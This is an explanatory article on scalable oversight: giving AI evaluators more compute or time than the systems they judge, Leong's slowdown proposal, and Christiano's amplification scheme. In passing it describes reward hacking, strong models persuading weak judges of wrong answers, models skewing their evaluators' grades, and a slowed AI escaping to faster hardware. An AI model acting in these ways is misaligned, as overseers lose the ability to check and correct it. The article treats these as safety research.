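# Giving evaluators more thinking time or computing power than the AI systems they judge

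## What it means to give an evaluator more computation

AI developers rely on judgements of their systems' outputs to train the systems and to test whether they are fit for use. The judge may be a person, another AI model, or people and models working together. Letting the judge use more computation than the system it judges can make its verdicts more reliable. Suppose a language model writes a program in 1,000 tokens (the word fragments such models read and write), and a second model may use 20,000 tokens to check it. The second model has room, which the first did not, to go through the code line by line, generate inputs that might break it, trace what the program would do with each, and return to a passage that looked odd the first time.

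The **evaluator** is whatever does the judging, and the **evaluatee** is the AI system whose outputs it judges. In the example, both could be copies of the same model. The evaluator would then differ only in its larger computation budget and would have no knowledge that the evaluatee lacks.

### From a verdict to a training signal

In training, developers turn a verdict into a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that high-reward outputs become more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how this works for programming. The team takes a repair that programmers made to real software and separates the repair from the tests that came with it. After confirming that the tests fail on the broken software and pass on the repaired version, the team gives a model the broken software and a description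 of the problem. It then runs the tests on the model's code and gives the reward if they pass.

The training algorithm relies only on the evaluator's scores, so the evaluator's mistakes affect what the model learns. Training reinforces whatever the model did to write a wrong program that passes, and it discourages good work when a correct program fails. A model can also learn to earn a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model with internet access might look up the original repair and copy it.

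Supervision breaks down more thoroughly when the system being judged can do things the evaluator cannot check at all. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let a strong model choose an answer and argue for it to a weaker judge model, which could ask questions. The strong model convinced the judge as easily when its answer was wrong as when it was right. A reward based on these verdicts would favour a persuasive error as much as the truth. Kenton and colleagues measured only the judgements and did not train a model on them, so they inferred the harm to training, though such harm seems hard to avoid.

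### Scalable oversight

This general problem is called scalable oversight, a term whose focus has shifted from limited human time to limited human ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who used it for the problem of training AI effectively with a limited amount of human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

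Extra computation helps far more obviously when an evaluator lacks time than when it lacks knowledge. An experiment by Bowman and colleagues tested people under both conditions. In one task, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. In the other, they answered specialised exam questions, many of them on subjects they had never studied. Both groups could consult an unreliable chatbot, and they beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Without the chatbot, another half hour would have given the reading group enough time to read the story, but it would have done little for someone who had never learned the fact needed to answer an exam question.

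The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the shortage of time will matter more in practice, at least with systems not much smarter than people. A person could understand almost any single action by such a system after a long enough investigation, but the system will take far too many actions for a project to investigate each one at length. The project therefore has to limit the effort it spends on each action, and it will miss faults too subtle to find within that limit. On this view, scalable oversight aims to get more reliable judgements from the same amount of human effort.

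*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors, lists giving less capable overseers extra computational resources as a common theme of the field, but cautions that this might not work for superhuman systems. How far companies already use the approach depends on what counts as scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. However, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and Trębacz presented it as scalable oversight in practice in a talk with the same title.

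### Counting the computation

**Thinking time** is the computation used for one answer or judgement after training has ended. For a model, the unit can be reasoning tokens (the text it writes before its answer) or the number of separate runs; for a person, it is hours. Developers use training computation once, to set the model's parameters, and every later answer draws on it. The two amounts can vary independently, so a model with little training can still think for a long time.

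The **compute ratio** is the evaluator's computation per judgement divided by the evaluatee's computation per output. In the opening example it is 20,000 / 1,000 = 20. The evaluatee's reasoning counts as part of its computation, so if it wrote 19,000 tokens of reasoning before its 1,000 tokens of program, the ratio is 1. Token counts are unreliable when the evaluator and evaluatee are different models, because a token from a model with ten times as many active parameters takes roughly ten times as much computation.

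An evaluatee could often continue past 1,000 tokens if developers let it. **The limit** is the artificial cap they put on its speed, its reasoning tokens or its number of runs during training and testing to hold it there.

Computation also differs from calendar time. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number that is the product of two large primes. This took about 4,900 GPU-days, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). A single GPU would have needed more than thirteen years, but many worked in parallel, so Lu had the factors about two weeks after the main computation began.

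An evaluator can do the same with work that splits into independent pieces, such as trying a program on a thousand inputs. A single chain of reasoning can't be split this way because each step depends on the one before it, so more computation means a longer wait. According to the essay on oversight as a quantitative problem, AI agents may stand idle until a reviewer clears their next action, and training that updates a model as it goes works less well when verdicts arrive late.

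### Why checking is often easier than producing

Finding the factors of RSA-260 took thirteen processor-years. Checking them means dividing the number by the 130-digit factor that Lu posted, as Scientific American noted in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* (2026). Similarly, solving a sudoku involves trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a solution takes one look at each row, column and box.

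Producing an answer can take more computation than checking one because it can require searching through many candidates. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that anyone who can check answers can also produce them by testing candidates until one passes. If a fraction p of all candidates is correct, random guessing needs 1/p checks on average, and for a sudoku grid p is extremely small. The P versus NP question in computer science is, roughly, whether cleverer methods can always avoid this search, so that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

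Language models can use modestly less computation to check answers than to write them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on 181 mathematics problems. GPT-4o either wrote the answers itself or checked those of a much smaller model. Accuracy was the same both ways, but GPT-4o used an average of 483 tokens per prompt when writing and 193 when checking.

By the same reasoning, the evaluator's advantage disappears as p grows, because production gets easier and checking does not. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a producer needs only one correct answer, while a checker has to classify every borderline case correctly. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Fact-checking an essay can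 take longer than writing it, and anybody can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years. Some preparation can restore the evaluator's advantage: an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program. But that advantage comes from information and has little to do with thinking time.

A long argument with one subtle flaw is the most difficult case. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually quick, but finding it requires a search, so the hard part of the work moves from the producer to the checker. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems from three of that year's leading models and had human experts mark every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input. The human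 markers noticed, but an AI evaluator accepted the step. The marking took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution, while Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most 15 minutes to write one. Those hours include several rounds of review, and human hours aren't directly comparable to machine minutes, but checking the solutions still took a lot of work.

Pandit and colleagues are nevertheless hopeful. When they had the three models mark their own solutions, the share of steps a model marked correctly was consistently higher than the share it had got right. This comparison makes the models look somewhat better at evaluation than they are, because an evaluator that accepted every step without reading it would agree with the human markers on exactly the steps that were right, making the two shares equal. A higher marking score therefore shows some ability to find errors, but not necessarily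 a large one.

The Qwen Team argue that in programming, the old intuition that checking work is easier than producing it is now reversing. Models easily produce complicated, plausible software, but it is harder to tell whether the software does what the user wanted, which the user often cannot spell out until something goes wrong. More thinking helps only partly, because an evaluator cannot recover unstated requirements by studying the code.

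### Compute ratio and effective advantage

A large compute budget does not guarantee a good check. The quality of the check depends on the evaluator's **effective advantage**, which is how much more reliably it finds faults than the evaluatee produces faults that go unnoticed. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 30 of them with a serious fault, and an evaluator with a compute ratio of 20 catches 27 of the faulty programs and misses three. The next version of the model writes only 10 faulty programs, but the faults are subtler, and the same evaluator catches two and misses eight. The compute ratio is still 20, but the evaluator has lost most of its effective advantage.

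*Hard2Verify* reports a case in which extra computation made almost no difference to an evaluator's score. Pandit and colleagues scored evaluators by combining the share of correct steps they accept (a) with the share of wrong steps they reject (r) in the formula 2ar/(a + r), expressed as a percentage. An evaluator that accepts every step has r = 0 and so scores zero. When they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from low to high, its score rose from about 60 to 71. They then tried to match that gain by running the model up to sixteen times at low effort and taking a majority vote on each step. Sixteen runs used about sixteen times as much computation as one, but the score barely changed. Their explanation is that checking a proof is sequential work, so many hurried readings can't replace a careful one.

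OpenAI's code reviewer, by contrast, is a useful check at a low compute ratio. Trębacz and colleagues varied how many tokens the new reviewer could use to look for serious problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It still found a large share of them with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. They suggest that writing a correct change requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few well-chosen checks. As the budget shrank, however, the reviewer's success fell faster on code that OpenAI's model had written than on human code. This comparison is especially important because the writer and reviewer are the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only problems that somebody had already found. Effective advantage depends on the faults that everyone missed, which such a test cannot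 include.

### Three ways to create the advantage

Developers can raise the compute ratio by slowing the evaluatee down, so that the evaluator gets through far more work in the same period, or by giving the evaluator more compute. They can give it more compute by building a larger evaluator from many runs of a fast model, each handling part of the job, or by letting a single judge model think longer before it gives its verdict.

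With any of these, the evaluator's advantage has to hold under harder conditions than those in the opening example. The evaluatee may have information that the evaluator lacks, or may be the better model, and training may push it, over many attempts, towards whatever the evaluator tends to miss. Where developers have limited how long a system may think, somebody will want to lift the limit, because a system that may think for only 1,000 tokens is of little use. The system may have been aligned under the limit, in the sense that it reliably did what its developers intended while an evaluator could catch it if it did not, but it is a further question whether it will stay aligned once the limit is gone.

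## Slowing down the AI being evaluated

One way to give an evaluator more thinking time than the AI it judges is to slow that AI down. Lester Leong suggested this in *Slowed ASI a possible technical strategy for alignment* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong about artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than any person. If such a system needed a month to write a page, people would have a month to check each page before the next one arrived.

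### Intelligence as a product of three factors

Leong starts from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a machine to outdo people. It could have better thoughts (quality), have thoughts of human quality much faster (speed), or combine the work of many minds (collective superintelligence). Leong multiplies the three:

total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

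If an average person scores 1 on each factor, a single system with ten times human quality, running at human speed, scores 10. At a twentieth of human speed it scores 0.5, less than one person, though each of its thoughts is as good as before. Developers could therefore keep raising quality, provided they cut the other two factors by at least as much. Leong imagines a plant that takes 30 to 40 years to produce a theory as good as relativity, which took Einstein about ten. The delay wouldn't make the theory worse, and people could follow its development.

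Nobody has a unit for quality, so the equation is a rough picture at best. The proposal works only if slowing a model down doesn't reduce its quality. For a language model this is nearly true by definition, since it writes the same text whether the computer takes a second or an hour. Cutting the number of reasoning tokens is different, because the model stops before it has finished and may give a worse answer. The proposal also requires that a lower-quality evaluator can catch up when given extra time, which is much less certain. In a follow-up post, *AI alignment via slow substrates early empirical results* (2024), Leong mentions the common objection that a chimpanzee would not discover relativity in a million years, and he leaves open whether some gaps in quality are too large for any slowdown to make up for.

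Leong would use slowness either as an extra safeguard on top of other alignment methods or in place of the many copies in iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's scheme for building a stronger overseer from many runs of a trusted model.

### Why slow chemistry and not a slower chip

Developers could slow an AI by lowering a chip's clock speed or adding a delay in software. Leong wants a limit that is harder to undo, set by a material that physically cannot compute above some low speed. He lists four candidates. DNA computers calculate through reactions between DNA molecules. Some chemical computers use the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, in which a mixture oscillates between states, and treat the oscillations as signals. Enzyme-based computers represent information in the rates and products of reactions, and membrane computers represent it in the movement of molecules between compartments.

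A commenter on the first post thought it would be easier to slow an AI on standard computers. The commenter guessed that a special substrate was meant to stop the AI from copying itself to other machines or raising its own speed. The AI might still write a version of itself for ordinary hardware, but having to do so would be a large obstacle to a takeover. Leong conceded that ordinary computers should work in theory. He had considered simulating a slow environment on a fast machine but agreed that this would make escape easier.

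The substrate gives less protection than it appears to. Leong expects developers to begin training on fast hardware and finish on the slow substrate. By the time they move the AI, a capable model has already run at full speed, and its parameters are in a file that somebody could copy. Slow steps also do not guarantee a small amount of computation. A test tube of DNA carries out an enormous number of reactions at once, so a DNA computer may be slow on a single chain of reasoning but fast on a search that splits into independent pieces.

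Slow chemistry also seems unnecessary for the language models of 2026. A language model computes only when other software runs it to produce the next token, so developers can pause it after each output for as long as the evaluator needs. This gives the evaluator the same extra time on an ordinary computer as slow chemistry would, provided the developers control that computer. A slow substrate would matter if they lost that control.

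### Slowing and confinement

In the first post, Leong argues that slowing an AI is different from boxing it, which means restricting its contact with the outside world. He says a boxed superintelligence keeps all its abilities and may outwit the people guarding it and get past the barriers around it, while a slowed one works at a pace that lets people watch and step in.

A summary of Bostrom's book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) similarly lists boxing and "stunting" as separate ways to limit what an AI can do. Stunting means restricting the AI's mental abilities or its information, and one of Bostrom's examples is running it on slow hardware. He also warned that the right amount is hard to find, because an AI with too little stunting might improve itself and one with too much is useless.

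In his second post, Leong gives up part of the first answer. He writes that simply keeping a superintelligence on slow computers would amount to boxing after all, because with unlimited time it would find a way out and onto faster hardware. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, explains that each form of superintelligence could in time create the others, so a slow system of very high quality might design a fast one. Leong therefore makes the narrower claim that slowing an AI gives weaker evaluators enough time to supervise and align it, and that the alignment then has to provide the safety. The proposal thus depends almost entirely on what evaluators can do with the time.

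In 2026 Leong extended the idea into a "finite game" argument that a fast enough overseer could prevent catastrophe from an AI of any intelligence. A commenter objected that the necessary checking is computationally intractable.

### The StarCraft II test

Leong looked for evidence of how much a slowdown handicaps a capable AI by using StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. He used TextStarCraft II, an environment that Ma and colleagues built in 2023 so that language models could play the game.

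The environment uses fixed rules to turn the state of the game into text that covers resources, units, buildings, work in progress, research and what the player knows about the enemy. It sends several of these descriptions to the model in one prompt. The model, here OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, summarises the situation, guesses at the enemy's strategy, suggests its own and writes a list of actions. The game carries out the actions in order, even when no new reply has arrived, so a short delay does little harm.

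Leong slowed the model by adding a delay before each reply. He left the model's parameters unchanged and assumed its quality was unaffected. The average reply took 6.153 seconds without the delay, so a 100% slowdown added 6.153 seconds and a 500% slowdown added nearly 31.

In the original experiments, the game paused while it waited for the model, which won 11 of 20 games against the built-in Level 5 ("Hard") player and 84% against Level 4. Slowing the model down would have no effect in a game that pauses, so Leong let the game run continuously. The model's win rate against Level 5 then fell to zero even before he added any delay, so he switched to Level 1 ("Very Easy") and recorded ten games at each setting.

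| Slowdown | Average time per reply | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 |

Ten games per setting are enough to show that the model's performance collapses somewhere in this range, but too few to locate the collapse precisely. For instance, seven wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate between about 35% and 93%.

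Leong describes one of the lost games, in which the model noticed a ground attack on one of its bases and correctly recommended buildings that would produce more troops. By the time its orders took effect, the situation had changed, and it lost the battle. Leong concludes that the model kept making the right decisions and lost because it was slow. But according to the log, nearly fourteen minutes into the game the model judged that it was still in the early stage, counted its 32 workers as an army, and had left 12,120 units of minerals unspent. The delay may have caused some of this, but it doesn't explain counting workers as an army.

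The test shows that delay makes a model lose real-time games. Leong admits that this is obvious in the extreme case, since a player who is slow enough never acts. He was more interested in how performance declined as the delay grew. The buffer of queued actions probably explains why the first 12 extra seconds made the model lose only one game in ten.

The experiment provides very little evidence about supervision because nobody in it judged anyone's work. A program following fixed rules won by reacting sooner, which is a different skill from finding the flaw in a proof or a piece of software. The added delay also left the compute ratio unchanged, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did the same computation for each reply and then waited. Slowing the AI being evaluated raises the ratio only if the evaluator computes during the wait.

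Leong had described a more relevant experiment in the comments on his first post. A stronger model would run slowly while a weaker model ran fast. The experiment would test whether the weaker model could supervise the stronger one on a task where its supervision would fail if both ran at the same speed. When he wrote the second post, he still hoped to run this experiment.

### What the commenters found

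One commenter wanted Leong to measure how many actions one player takes for each action of the other, instead of using seconds and percentages. A researcher could then plot playing strength against that ratio and see how the curve changes with larger models or more training. The commenter also suggested that the sudden collapse happens because even a skilled player can't affect something that starts and finishes between two of its actions.

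Leong replied that he had considered action ratios, but the framework did not record the built-in player's actions in enough detail. Having two language models play each other would solve that, but the framework could not run such a game in real time. Actions also take different amounts of time, so a simple count might be misleading. The commenter answered that these were reasons to switch from StarCraft II to a much simpler game, such as tic-tac-toe on a large board or a continuous version of Pong.

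The commenter's more serious criticism was that the slowed model played worse than it had to. GPT-3.5 Turbo had never learned to play at a speed disadvantage. A player practised at this would build automatic defences, invest in its economy and avoid battles that demand quick reactions. A safety test that slows a system without first training it to play slowed will therefore make slowed systems look weaker, and so safer, than they are. The commenter's remedy was to train agents from scratch at many speed ratios, so that there is a competent player at each ratio.

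Leong thought that reasoning models might escape this problem, because they could work out during the game that they were too slow and change strategy without further training. He also thought they would be the most vulnerable to a slowdown, because so much of their ability comes from thinking at the time of use. These predictions are in tension, since a model that adapts to its own slowness loses less from it, which is what the commenter was warning about.

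Another reader noticed a bug in the log, where the game blocked the player from building an assimilator (a gas-collecting building) for lack of a pylon. StarCraft II has no such rule. Leong agreed and promised to fix the bug. It affected every speed setting alike, so it probably does not explain the decline.

### The compute ratio and the calendar

A StarCraft II game keeps running while a player thinks. The world also keeps moving while people supervise AI, and a high compute ratio doesn't give them more time. Suppose an evaluatee takes one minute to write a program and a model evaluator takes 20 minutes to check it on the same kind of chip. If both move to chips that are 100 times faster, the compute ratio is still 20, but the pair now does in a day what used to take more than three months. A safety committee that meets once a month then has 100 times as much to discuss.

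People read at roughly the same speed every year, and their institutions move even more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Faster evaluator models can keep up with such a change in their own work, but legislatures and people deciding whether to trust an evaluator's report need calendar time.

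A developer can give people that time without slowing the model's answers. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that work on preventing risks could keep up with what AI can do. In November, he set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. After finishing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait that long before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The company could carry on with its previous model in the meantime.

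Amodei's plan targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. In the full version, each model would design its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. Partial self-improvement is already happening. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the safety nonprofit METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

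Leong would slow the model's thinking. The waiting period instead delays a model's influence on its successor without slowing the model, so evaluators have two or three months to examine it before it has that influence. They choose how much computation to use in that time, so the compute ratio might be high or low.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Even a small job can fill two weeks. Marking the *Hard2Verify* proofs took more hours than two weeks contain, so finishing in that time would require several people working in parallel. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that this let the company move staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those repairs show what people can do with extra weeks, though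 they concern the company's own defences and not its ability to judge a model's outputs.

Two analyses estimate how much a waiting period would delay more powerful AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The two analyses agree fairly well, but both rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so the second does little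 to confirm the first.

Lifland supports the waiting period and wants it longer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is much harsher about the 14 days. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's offer is like slowing down to 85.

These estimates measure when powerful AI arrives, but a wait is also meant to allow time for testing. A 60-day wait could give evaluators two months to test each new model before it affects the next, even if the whole series finished only four months later. Whether two months is enough depends on how hard the faults are to find, which these estimates don't measure.

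### Efficient software and faster rivals

Leong himself raised a problem with slowing an AI through its hardware. Even old computers are faster than people at some tasks, such as multiplication, where calculators from the 1960s beat the best mental arithmetician. He thought better software might one day let a machine from the 1980s match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A computer that seems safely slow today could then think quickly without new hardware.

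The starting gap is also very large. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's figure that digital components can run ten million times faster than neurons, so components slowed by a factor of a thousand would still be ten thousand times faster. Component speed is not the same as speed of thought, since a computer may need many more steps than a brain to reach the same idea, but better software reduces the number of steps. Leong takes this as a reason to prefer chemical substrates. Yet a physical ceiling limits only the number of steps per second, and efficient software gets more thinking out of each step on any substrate. Developers would have to measure how quickly the AI solves problems and tighten the limit whenever its software improved.

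Competition is a harder problem. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, points out that methods such as boxing and stunting mostly stall a superintelligence and do not make it safe to use at full capacity. Somebody less careful may then build an unrestricted AI that overtakes it. The StarCraft II result supports this objection at least as well as it supports Leong. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually beat Level 4 when the game waited for it, but an extra half-minute per reply made it lose every game to the weakest opponent available. A company that permanently slowed its AI would put its own product at the same disadvantage.

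Leong's narrower claim partly addresses this, because the system would need to be slow only while evaluators align it. The company would release it later but could then compete at full speed. The commenter on his first post still doubted that such an approach would be useful in practice, because progress was already so fast and so hard to stop.

How long a developer can delay depends on how far behind its rivals are. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland also considers this rivalry, but he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and that the two countries would therefore probably have to slow down together.

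## Building a slow evaluator from many runs of a fast model

Developers can also get a high compute ratio by making the evaluator slower and more thorough while leaving the evaluatee at full speed. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a scheme of this kind called ALBA. A person directs many runs of a fast, already trusted model on the parts of one question and combines the results. Together, the person and the model take far longer than the model alone but should judge better. They train a new fast model, and many runs of that model make up the next evaluator.

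### The loop

Christiano (2017) described ALBA in a set of slides as a way to bootstrap the reward function for reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that most current models go through. He wanted an aligned version of whatever kind of AI works, because developers who have to give up performance for alignment will be tempted to skimp on it. The finished model therefore has to run as fast as an ordinary one, and ALBA uses the slow evaluator, which Christiano calls the overseer, only during training.

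The scheme later became known as iterated distillation and amplification. A guest post, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explains the problem it addresses. A model trained to imitate people is fairly safe but can't become much more capable than they are. A model rewarded for results in the world may far outdo people, but the reward only approximates what they want, and the best way to earn it could be disastrous. The scheme instead has each model learn from an evaluator somewhat more capable than itself, and the evaluator's standards come from a person.

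```
model = distill(person)                   # weaker than the person, but fast
repeat:
    evaluator = amplify(person, model)    # person + many runs + memory and tools
    model = distill(evaluator)            # new fast model, trained by the evaluator
```

**Amplification** builds the slow evaluator from many runs of a fast model. In one of Christiano's examples, a person has an hour to think about a question and may consult the model thousands of times. **Distillation** then trains the next fast model. In ALBA, this model learns from the rewards the evaluator gives its answers.

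Iterated distillation and amplification leaves the method of distillation open, so the new model may also learn by copying the evaluator's answers. A commenter on the guest post considered copying safe and reward unsafe, and wanted separate names for the two. With copying, it is at least clear what the model approximates. Suppose the first model is useless and the person gets two assistants in every round. After n rounds, the model imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people (1, 3, 7, then 15). A model trained on reward may instead learn to give any answer the evaluator scores highly, including answers no member of that group would have given. Christiano's original scheme has this weakness, and it is also the version in which the evaluator uses its extra computation to judge another system's work.

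The guest post compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure runs the network many times to look further ahead and find a better move. Training then teaches the network to predict the search's choice directly, which makes the next search stronger. This continues until the network already predicts what the search will find. The rules of Go determine who won, which provides an outside standard for the search's moves, whereas the standard in Christiano's scheme is only implicit in how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

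### One round in numbers

Suppose a trusted model, M0, answers any question in one second, and developers want to train a better model, M1, to review software. M1 reads a program with 30 functions and writes a review in one second. A person then has to grade that review with the help of 100 runs of M0. One run splits the job into parts. Sixty runs check the functions, two for each function, and another 30 examine how the rest of the program uses each one. Eight runs settle disagreements, and the last compares the findings with M1's review and proposes a grade.

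The compute ratio, excluding the person's time, is (100 × 1 second) / 1 second = 100. Many of the runs can happen in parallel, so the verdict might arrive after about four seconds, but this doesn't change the ratio.

If the training works perfectly, M1 learns to write a review in one second that is as good as the one that took 100 seconds. The old evaluator can still spend 100 seconds on each of M1's reviews, 100 times as long as M1 took to write it. But it loses most of its advantage because M1 is now as skilled at reviewing programs as it is. The developers have to rebuild that advantage from 100 runs of M1.

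| Round | Model in training | Evaluator | Compute ratio | Evaluator's work, in runs of M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 | 100 runs of M0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | M2 | 100 runs of M1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | M3 | 100 runs of M2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

After three perfect rounds, M3 would do in one second what M0 needed a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, to do. Real distillation loses something each time. If each new model were only as good as ten runs of the previous one, M3 would be only as good as 1,000 runs of M0. The table also assumes that the work can still be split into one-second pieces in every round.

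Grading every answer this way would multiply the compute needed for training by about a hundred, so the evaluator can only grade a sample. Christiano estimates the added compute as the amount needed to make training robust, plus the share of answers the evaluator grades multiplied by the compute it uses per judgement. He would be happy with a total of 20%, from 10% + 0.01% × 1,000. In the example above, grading one review in a thousand would add 0.1% × 100 = 10%. A model that uses less compute and has learned to predict the evaluator's grades would then have to score the other 999, with far less than 100 seconds for each.

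### What each step must preserve

Christiano supports the scheme by outlining a proof by induction. The person at the start is benign, meaning roughly that they are not trying to cause harm. If distillation always turns a benign evaluator into a benign model, and amplification always turns a benign model into a benign evaluator, then every model in the series is benign. He notes that small chances of failure may grow from round to round, and that he has not stated either condition formally.

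Distillation has to pass on the evaluator's aims, and the new model has to keep them in situations unlike those it was trained on. The argument still holds if the new model is less capable than the evaluator. Amplification has to add ability without adding new aims.

The scheme also needs amplification to keep working at every level of ability. The guest post assumes that, above some threshold of general ability, a person with enough time, memory and equally intelligent assistants can eventually solve any problem that a system of any intelligence could solve. It also assumes that at least some people are above this threshold. If there were a kind of question that even 100 runs of a model could not answer, the loop would stall there, however many rounds the developers ran.

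In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) illustrate how many copies of a model might judge better than one, using the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can wait ten years to see which design works better, and a snap judgement would be poor. So one copy estimates construction costs, another assesses how well each route serves particular groups of passengers, another searches for risks, and a person weighs the findings. They point out that this cooperation can be very inefficient and still be useful, because even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, the next model has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and they avoid the office politics of human teams.

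Training a separate model for each round is expensive, so Christiano also considered training a single model with an evaluator built from that model's own current runs. He worried that the model might influence the evaluator's grades, and that the altered grades might reward more of the same influence. To prevent this, the person would sometimes have to judge without the model or consult an older version of it. In 2017 he estimated a chance of perhaps as high as 50% that the basic strategy would eventually produce benign, state-of-the-art models.

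### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that amplification could preserve alignment at all. MIRI published his criticism in May 2018, with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs (MIRI, 2018).

Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling slips of paper, and the room as a whole carries on a conversation in Chinese. Searle used this to argue that the room understands nothing. Yudkowsky thinks the whole room can understand Chinese although the person inside does not. He adds that the person can't use the room to order the food they like, because they don't know which slips concern food. In the same way, a large assembly of well-meaning assistants might work out something that none of them understands, and their good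 intentions would then have no effect on what the assembly does.

Yudkowsky's example is Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical method for training neural networks. In his example, each assistant works for a single day, starts with only arithmetic, and can learn some algebra by the evening. He can't see how a long line of such assistants would invent the method unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of some larger program. In that case, none of them could tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

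Christiano replied that he was not relying on the claim that a system with aligned parts is aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as training that rewards a model for getting past its judges. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He agreed that aligned assistants could together carry out a harmful optimisation, and said amplification works only if it can raise ability without causing this. He thought the disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be broken into parts, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

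So both accept that aligned parts are not enough, and the dispute is about whether people can find safe ways to combine them. In the software example, if a security hole involves four functions that are each harmless alone, an evaluator run that checks only one of them will find nothing wrong, and more such runs won't help. Someone has to think to ask about the four functions together, which may require an understanding that the combined runs lack.

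Yudkowsky also asked how an amplified system would know that its answers were improving. He imagined a Go network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. If its designers repeatedly trained new networks to imitate longer runs, the extra running time would soon stop helping, and they couldn't tell without knowing who won the games. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people, even those with only a short time each, to converge on good enough answers. If he is wrong, raising the compute ratio will eventually stop helping.

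Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about distillation. Christiano's idea excited Yudkowsky because he thought a perfect imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person. But imitating something exactly can be harder than outperforming it. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. An imperfect imitation might have a hidden fault, like a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible, and relied instead on techniques for worst-case reliability and on informed oversight, in which the evaluator also sees why the model chose its answer. He wrote that he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if somebody convinced him that either was impossible.

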